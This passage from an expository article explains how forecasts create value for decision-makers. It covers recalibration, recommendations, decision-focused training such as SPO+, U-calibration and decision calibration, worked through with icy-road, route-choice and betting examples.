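The value of a forecast also depends on whether users can correct an error later. An electricity buyer who waits for the spot price can still use tomorrow's forecast, while one who has bought a month ahead is committed. A farmer can't recover seed that died in a dry spell. Improving the early forecast adds little if users can correct their decisions cheaply. Otherwise, the forecast has to arrive before they commit themselves, so extra skill at a shorter lead time doesn't help them.

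Finally, skill has to improve in the parts of the forecast that affect the decision, not just on average. For a water supplier those are droughts, and for a battery owner they are the hours and quantiles that determine the trades.

These conditions determine how much a forecast can matter, but whether it helps or harms depends on the decision rule. The French buyer with the low threshold often changed plans because of long-range forecasts and could not reverse a purchase. That buyer did better by acting on the forecast less often.

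## Raising the value of a forecast that is used sub-optimally

In the icy-road example, the user with a trigger of 0.5 pays 16.25 a day with forecast B, while an optimal user of B pays 11.25. B is calibrated, so the extra 5 a day comes entirely from the user's rule. In other cases the rule is sound and the probabilities are wrong. A forecaster who wants to reduce the loss needs to know whether the rule or the probabilities are at fault, because a remedy for one can fail to help the other or make it worse.

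### Correcting the probabilities

If users take a miscalibrated forecast at face value, the forecaster can use past results to correct it. A common method, isotonic regression, replaces each forecast probability with the observed frequency of the event, adjusted where necessary so that a higher forecast never gets a lower corrected value than a lower forecast does. Suppose a forecaster has issued each of four probabilities on 100 days.

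| Forecast | Days with the event | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 0.60 |

The event followed forecasts of 0.2 more often than forecasts of 0.4. The method treats this as chance and pools the two groups.

The forecaster can correct forecasts without knowing any user's costs. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that, given enough data, isotonic regression does about as well under every proper score as the best correction that keeps the forecasts in order. If the forecaster allows corrections that change the order, no finite record is enough to estimate how much users could gain, even if similar forecasts must receive similar corrections.

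Tiny errors in probability can matter a great deal to someone who acts at a threshold. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, give the example of a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on the half of days when it stays dry and 49.99% on the half when it rains. Each forecast is within 0.01 percentage points of 50%, which would be calibrated if given every day, but a person who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day.

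Their remedy is to add random noise to the forecast. If the noise is uniform between −1 and +1 percentage points, this person takes the umbrella on about half of days, whatever the weather, and so is right about half the time. More generally, if the forecasts are on average ε away from calibrated ones, suitable noise limits the loss from miscalibration to the order of √ε for any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The method requires no record of outcomes, but a forecaster who had one could do much better in this example by reversing the forecasts.

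Recalibration does not help the user with the 0.5 trigger, because B needs no correction. It can also make decisions worse when the forecaster's error offsets the user's, as with the forecaster who doubled every probability.

### Simpler forecasts, recommendations and training

A forecaster who knows what decision a user faces can send only the number needed for it. A wind producer who offers whatever number the forecaster sends will do better with the right quantile than with the mean. The right quantile depends on the producer's costs, so the forecaster will send the wrong one if those costs change and nobody reports it.

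A recommendation goes further and leaves the user no calculation at all. If the user with the 0.5 trigger always followed advice to protect whenever B exceeds 0.15, the expense would fall from 16.25 to 11.25. But suppose the user follows only a share *c* of the recommendations to protect, chosen at random, and otherwise leaves the road unprotected. The average expense is then

11.25*c* + 30(1 − *c*),

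which is below 16.25 only if *c* exceeds 73%. Compliance may well be lower than that, because 60% of these recommendations turn out to be false alarms. Bolton and Katok's students also departed from their defaults less readily on a recommendation than on a probability, which is a reason to send both.

A forecaster who misjudges the user's costs can also give bad advice. If traffic disruption unknown to the forecaster raises the true cost of protection to 40, following the advice would cost 30 a day, compared with 22.50 under the user's own trigger. An adviser should therefore ask why a trigger looks wrong before overriding it.

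Training the user to act at a probability of 0.15 saves 5 a day, the same as perfect compliance, and a trained user can adjust the trigger when the price of gritting changes. Training would save nothing with forecast A, because A never gives a probability between 0.15 and 0.5, so the best time to train the user is before a switch to a more detailed forecast. Switching from A to B raises this user's expenses without training but saves 1.25 a day with it. Bolton and Katok's second study suggests that explanation alone may not be enough.

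### Training the model on the cost of decisions

A forecaster can also leave the user's rule alone and fit the forecasting model to the decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, set out the standard version for problems where costs are uncertain and the total cost is linear in them, such as choosing a route when travel times are uncertain. Let *c* be the true costs, *ĉ* the predicted ones, and *w*\*(*ĉ*) the choice that would be cheapest if the prediction were exact. The loss for training is

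*c*·*w*\*(*ĉ*) − *c*·*w*\*(*c*),

the extra cost of acting on the prediction instead of the truth. A computer can't easily minimise this loss, because most small changes in a prediction leave the decision alone and a few change it abruptly. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replace it with a convex substitute called SPO+:

max over *w* of (*c* − 2*ĉ*)·*w* + 2*ĉ*·*w*\*(*c*) − *c*·*w*\*(*c*).

For a choice between two routes, the SPO+ penalty is zero when the predicted difference in travel time has the right sign and is at least half the true difference. Below that threshold, the penalty rises in proportion to the shortfall. If the distribution of the quantities being forecast is fully known, continuous and symmetric about its mean, minimising SPO+ also minimises the original loss.

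Suppose a driver can take a main road or a back road. The back road always takes 30 minutes. The main road takes 20 minutes in light traffic, 24 in medium and 100 in heavy, and the three traffic levels are equally common. The forecaster's model can only fit a straight line through the main road's times for light, medium and heavy traffic.

| Training | Predicted minutes (light, medium, heavy) | Root mean squared error | Average journey | Average journey if the alternative takes 70 minutes |
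|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 8, 48, 88 | 17 | 26.7 | 38 |
| SPO+ | −11, 27, 65 | 27 | 24.7 | 48 |

With the line fitted by minimising squared error, the driver wrongly takes the back road in medium traffic. One of the lines that minimise SPO+ leads to the best route every time, although it predicts a negative travel time in light traffic. A model that could fit a curve would avoid the mistake even if it were trained on squared error. This is consistent with the experiments by Elmachtoub and Grigas, in which their method's advantage generally grew as the form of the prediction model became less suitable. In one comparison, a linear model trained with SPO+ beat random forests, a much more flexible method, even though the true relationship was highly nonlinear.

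The last column shows the main drawback. If the back road closes and the only alternative takes 70 minutes, a driver who follows the decision-trained line ends up in heavy traffic. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) reports a similar result. It compared several training methods on test problems whose constraints had changed, and ordinary squared-error training led to the best decisions in two of them, finding shortest paths and choosing portfolios.

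A possible compromise is to train the model on both prediction errors and decision losses, as *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) does. On problems such as budget allocation and portfolio choice, this led to better and steadier decisions than existing methods. The method requires an exact calculation of how each adjustment to the model changes the decision loss, which isn't always available.

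The choice of training data also affects a forecast's value. Liu (2026), in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, warns against collecting data simply where predictions are most uncertain. The driver in the example would gain little from learning whether heavy traffic means 90 minutes or 110, since the back road is better in both cases.

All these methods normally assume that the user, or a program acting for the user, picks the best action for the predicted costs. One could instead train a model on the losses of a user with a wrong trigger, and it would then learn to exaggerate its forecasts.

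### Distorting a forecast that other people read

Suppose the forecaster announces 0.5 whenever B's probability is 0.2 or 0.3. The user with the 0.5 trigger now protects on the right days and pays 11.25. But a second user, who pays 40 for protection and acts optimally on the announced probability, also protects on days when the risk is only 0.2 or 0.3.

| Change | User with the 0.5 trigger | Optimal reader who pays 40 |
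|---|---|---|
| None: publish B | 16.25 | 22.50 |
| Publish A instead | 12.50 | 25 |
| Publish B and privately advise the first user, who always complies | 11.25 | 22.50 |
| Publish B and correct the first user's trigger | 11.25 | 22.50 |
| Publish exaggerated probabilities | 11.25 | 30 |

The exaggeration saves the first user 5 a day and costs the second 7.50. It also lowers the forecaster's Brier skill score from 0.31 to 0.15. The second user could limit the loss by working out from the record that a forecast of 0.5 means 0.25. But the first user might notice this too and raise the trigger above 0.5, which would bring that user's expense back to 16.25. Private advice would avoid harming the second user or the skill score, and would leave the first user no exaggeration to correct for.

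Publishing A is a milder form of the same idea. It withholds detail that the first user handles badly, while keeping every probability correct. No calibrated forecast based on B's information is better for the first user, but the second user still loses 2.50 a day.

A forecaster can also withhold detail for their own benefit rather than the user's. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, study a sender who considers only forecasts that users can safely trust and picks the one that leads to the actions the sender prefers. For example, a gritting contractor with access to B could forecast 0.3 every day. An optimal user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.15 would then grit daily and pay 15 instead of 11.25. Calibration protects users from false probabilities but still lets a forecaster withhold information.

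### U-calibration and users with unknown costs

Public forecasters rarely know who will use their forecasts. They can still ask how badly the forecasts might serve any user who takes them at face value. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, compare each user's results with those of someone who always receives the event's overall frequency *o* as the forecast. The U-calibration error is the largest shortfall over all users with bounded payoffs:

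max over *S* of Σ [*S*(*q*ₜ, *y*ₜ) − *S*(*o*, *y*ₜ)],

where *S* ranges over all proper scoring rules with penalties between −1 and 1. It covers every such user because each user's decision problem defines a proper score.

A good Brier score doesn't guarantee a small U-calibration error. Kleinberg and colleagues consider an event that occurs half the time and a forecaster who always says 0 or 1 and is right in 80% of cases of each kind. The average Brier penalty is 0.20, which beats the 0.25 from always saying one half. Now consider a user who must bet for or against the event:

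| Bet | Event occurs | No event |
|---|---|---|
| For | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Against | −0.9 | +0.1 |

Betting for the event is better whenever its probability exceeds 0.1. A user who knows only that the event occurs half the time always bets for it and earns 0.4 on average. A user who trusts the forecaster bets against the event after every forecast of 0, although it occurs in 20% of those cases, and earns 0.3 on average. If the forecaster said 0.2 and 0.8 instead, this user would always bet for the event and earn 0.4.

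Replacing the Brier score with another score doesn't solve the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, for any single bounded proper score, forecasts can score as well as a constant forecast of the long-run frequency and still leave some user clearly worse off than that constant forecast would.

Calibration is enough to prevent this, since no user's total shortfall can exceed four times the total calibration error. But a forecaster who aims only for U-calibration can guarantee that the average shortfall shrinks faster. One method has an expected U-calibration error that grows only like √*T* over *T* forecasts, even if someone chooses the outcomes to make forecasting as hard as possible. The average shortfall per forecast therefore falls like 1/√*T*, to the order of 0.01 after 10,000 forecasts. No method can guarantee that average calibration error shrinks as fast.

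For yes-or-no events, one can check U-calibration with a Murphy diagram by plotting the forecast's curve against the curve for the constant forecast *o*. The largest gap by which the forecast's curve lies above the other, multiplied by twice the number of forecasts, is between half and all of the U-calibration error. In the betting example, the gap at a ratio of 0.1 is 0.05, and doubling it gives the 0.1 that the user loses per case. With more than two outcomes, the check is harder because a forecaster can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still have a large U-calibration error.

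A small U-calibration error means only that trusting the forecast is about as good as having no forecast. Forecasting 0.3 every day on the icy road gives an error of zero.

### Decision calibration

A stronger guarantee looks separately at the cases in which the user takes each action. A forecast is decision calibrated for a user if, for every action *a*,

E[(*Y* − *q*) × 1(*a* is the optimal action for *q*)] = 0.

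The average forecast on the days when the user protects must equal the frequency of the event on those days, and the same must hold for the days when the user does not protect. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* introduced a slightly weaker form of this condition, which requires the loss a user would calculate from the forecasts to equal the actual loss on average.

Suppose A's forecaster becomes timid and says 0.2 instead of 0.1, and 0.4 instead of 0.5. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.15 protects every day. The average forecast and the frequency of ice are both 0.3, so the forecast is decision calibrated for this user even though neither probability is right. It is not decision calibrated for a user with a ratio of 0.25, who still protects on the correct days but expects, from the forecasts, to pay 22.50 a day and actually pays 17.50.

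Decision calibration ensures that a user who follows the forecast has no swap regret, meaning they couldn't have done better by replacing one action with another every time they took it. A rule that uses the forecast's details may still do better. For example, the user with the ratio of 0.15 pays 15 a day with the timid forecast, but could pay 12.50 by leaving the road unprotected whenever the forecast is 0.2.

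Decision calibration is attractive mainly because it needs far less data than full calibration when there are many possible outcomes. If a program gives probabilities for ten skin diseases in steps of 10%, checking full calibration means checking the outcomes after each of 92,378 possible forecasts, whereas a doctor with three treatments has only three groups of cases to check. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* describes a method that corrects a forecast for all users with a limited number of actions, without making it less accurate. In tests on images of skin lesions and everyday objects, the corrected forecasts led to better decisions than forecasts corrected by existing recalibration methods. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient when there are many outcomes.

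### Users who choose with random error

The guarantees so far assume that users always take the optimal action for the forecast. Under this assumption, Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, show how to forecast a single quantity so that every user's average swap regret falls roughly like 1/√*T*. For forecasts of three or more quantities at once, they instead assume that users follow the logit model, with a parameter *η* (1/*s* in the earlier formula) that is larger for users who make fewer mistakes. This makes the forecaster's task easier because a logit user's behaviour changes gradually with the forecast. In the umbrella example, someone who always takes the action the forecast favours is wrong every day, but a logit user with an *η* of 20 and a payoff of 1 for each correct choice acts almost the same at 49.99% as at 50.01%, and is right on 49.9%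 of days.

Roth and Shi prove that average swap regret then falls roughly like 1/*T*^(1/3) for every logit user with at most *k* actions. The forecaster must know *k*, but not the users' utilities. The bound includes the term

(ln *k* + 1)/*η*

for the users' own mistakes, with utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To make the whole bound shrink to zero, the theorem lets *η* grow with √*T*, so it assumes that users make smaller errors when the sequence of forecasts is longer. If users stay as erratic as they were, this term doesn't shrink.

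The bound is also very loose in simple cases. The logit user on the icy road has an *s* of 5, which corresponds to an *η* of 20 when losses are rescaled so that the potential loss of 100 equals 1. The term allows for a loss of up to 8.5 a day from random errors, but the actual loss never exceeds about 1.4.

*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the results to users whose loss isn't linear in the outcome, such as risk-averse investors. It represents such losses with *m* features of the outcome. If users always take the optimal action, the number of past cases needed to check decision calibration grows at least as fast as √*m*. If they follow the logit model, the number doesn't depend on *m*, and the forecaster can correct an existing forecast without increasing its squared error. This result limits the gap between the loss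 users would calculate from the forecast and the loss they actually incur, but it doesn't make their choices less random.

Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, use a more demanding comparison. For example, they ask whether a farmer would have done better, on the days when the forecast led him to sow, by following another rule, such as sowing only if the soil is wet. Their method limits the average gain from any such rule in a chosen set, but the guarantee applies to users who take the optimal action for the forecast.

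### When to follow a partly calibrated forecast

A user who knows that a forecast is only partly calibrated could trust it anyway or act more cautiously. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) look for the decision rule with the highest worst-case expected utility across all patterns of true probabilities consistent with what the user knows about the forecast's calibration.

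If the forecast is decision calibrated for the user, the safest rule is to follow it. With the timid version of A, the user with the ratio of 0.15 could save money by leaving the road unprotected on days with a forecast of 0.2 if ice forms on only 10% of them. But the forecast would also be decision calibrated if ice formed on 50% of those days and on 10% of the days with a forecast of 0.4. Leaving the road unprotected at 0.2 would then cost 32.50 a day on average. Protecting it every day, as the forecast implies, costs 15 a day in both cases. Knowing that the forecast meets further calibration conditions doesn't change this advice.

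With weaker guarantees, the safest rule can differ from taking the forecast at face value. Suppose a user knows only that forecasts between 0.1 and 0.3 are right on average, and that their average is 0.2. The safest response to a forecast of 0.12 is to treat it as 0.2, so a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.15 should protect. If only the overall average is reliable, the safest rule is to ignore the forecast and take the best fixed action.

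Kiyani and colleagues tested a cautious rule of this kind on two sets of data. In one, the user chose how much capacity to provide for a bicycle rental scheme, and in the other, how much to invest in Californian housing. A neural network trained on squared error supplied the forecasts. Such training makes errors at least approximately uncorrelated with the forecasts, and the cautious rule relied only on this property. The table gives average utility in ordinary test data and in two artificial worst cases where the property still holds.

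| Data and rule | Ordinary test data | Worst case for following the forecast | Worst case for the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, follow the forecast | 0.474 | 0.393 | 0.402 |
| Bicycles, cautious rule | 0.463 | 0.412 | 0.410 |
| Housing, follow the forecast | 0.216 | 0.155 | 0.160 |
| Housing, cautious rule | 0.207 | 0.166 | 0.164 |

The cautious rule lowered utility by 2% for bicycles and 4% for housing in ordinary conditions, and raised it by 5% and 7% in the case designed to hurt people who follow the forecast. On these figures, the rule would do better on average only if that case arose more than 37% of the time for bicycles or 45% for housing. It makes sense for someone with a serious reason to expect conditions to change, but most users with a stable forecast would do better without it.

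Users who see several forecasts face a similar ambiguity, even if each is calibrated. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) points out that a rule that uses all of them may do better than any rule that uses only one.

### Misuse that the guarantees leave out

B is fully calibrated, so it has no U-calibration error and is decision calibrated for every user. But the user with the trigger of 0.5 still pays 16.25 a day when using B, more than the 15 a day for always protecting. This user also has swap regret, because the average loss is 16.67 on the days they leave the road unprotected, and protecting on all those days would have saved an average of 1.25 a day over the whole period.

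The guarantees fail here because they all assume that users respond optimally to the forecast, or nearly so. Roth and Shi note that their result extends beyond the logit model to any rule that is close to optimal and changes gradually with the forecast. A fixed trigger of 0.5 meets neither condition, because the user pays almost 35 a day too much when the forecast is just below 0.5, and the action changes abruptly at 0.5.

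The same limit applies to a shop that always orders the mean demand, a wind producer that moves only halfway from its usual offer to the forecast-based one, and users who stop complying after false alarms.

One part of decision calibration still applies when a user's trigger is wrong. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* defines it to require accurate estimates of a user's loss, even under decision rules that would suit someone else's costs. A trigger of 0.5 is such a rule, because it is optimal for someone whose protection costs 50. The forecaster can therefore use B's probabilities to show this user that the present trigger will cost 16.25 a day and that a trigger of 0.15 would cost 11.25, but the user still has to make the change.
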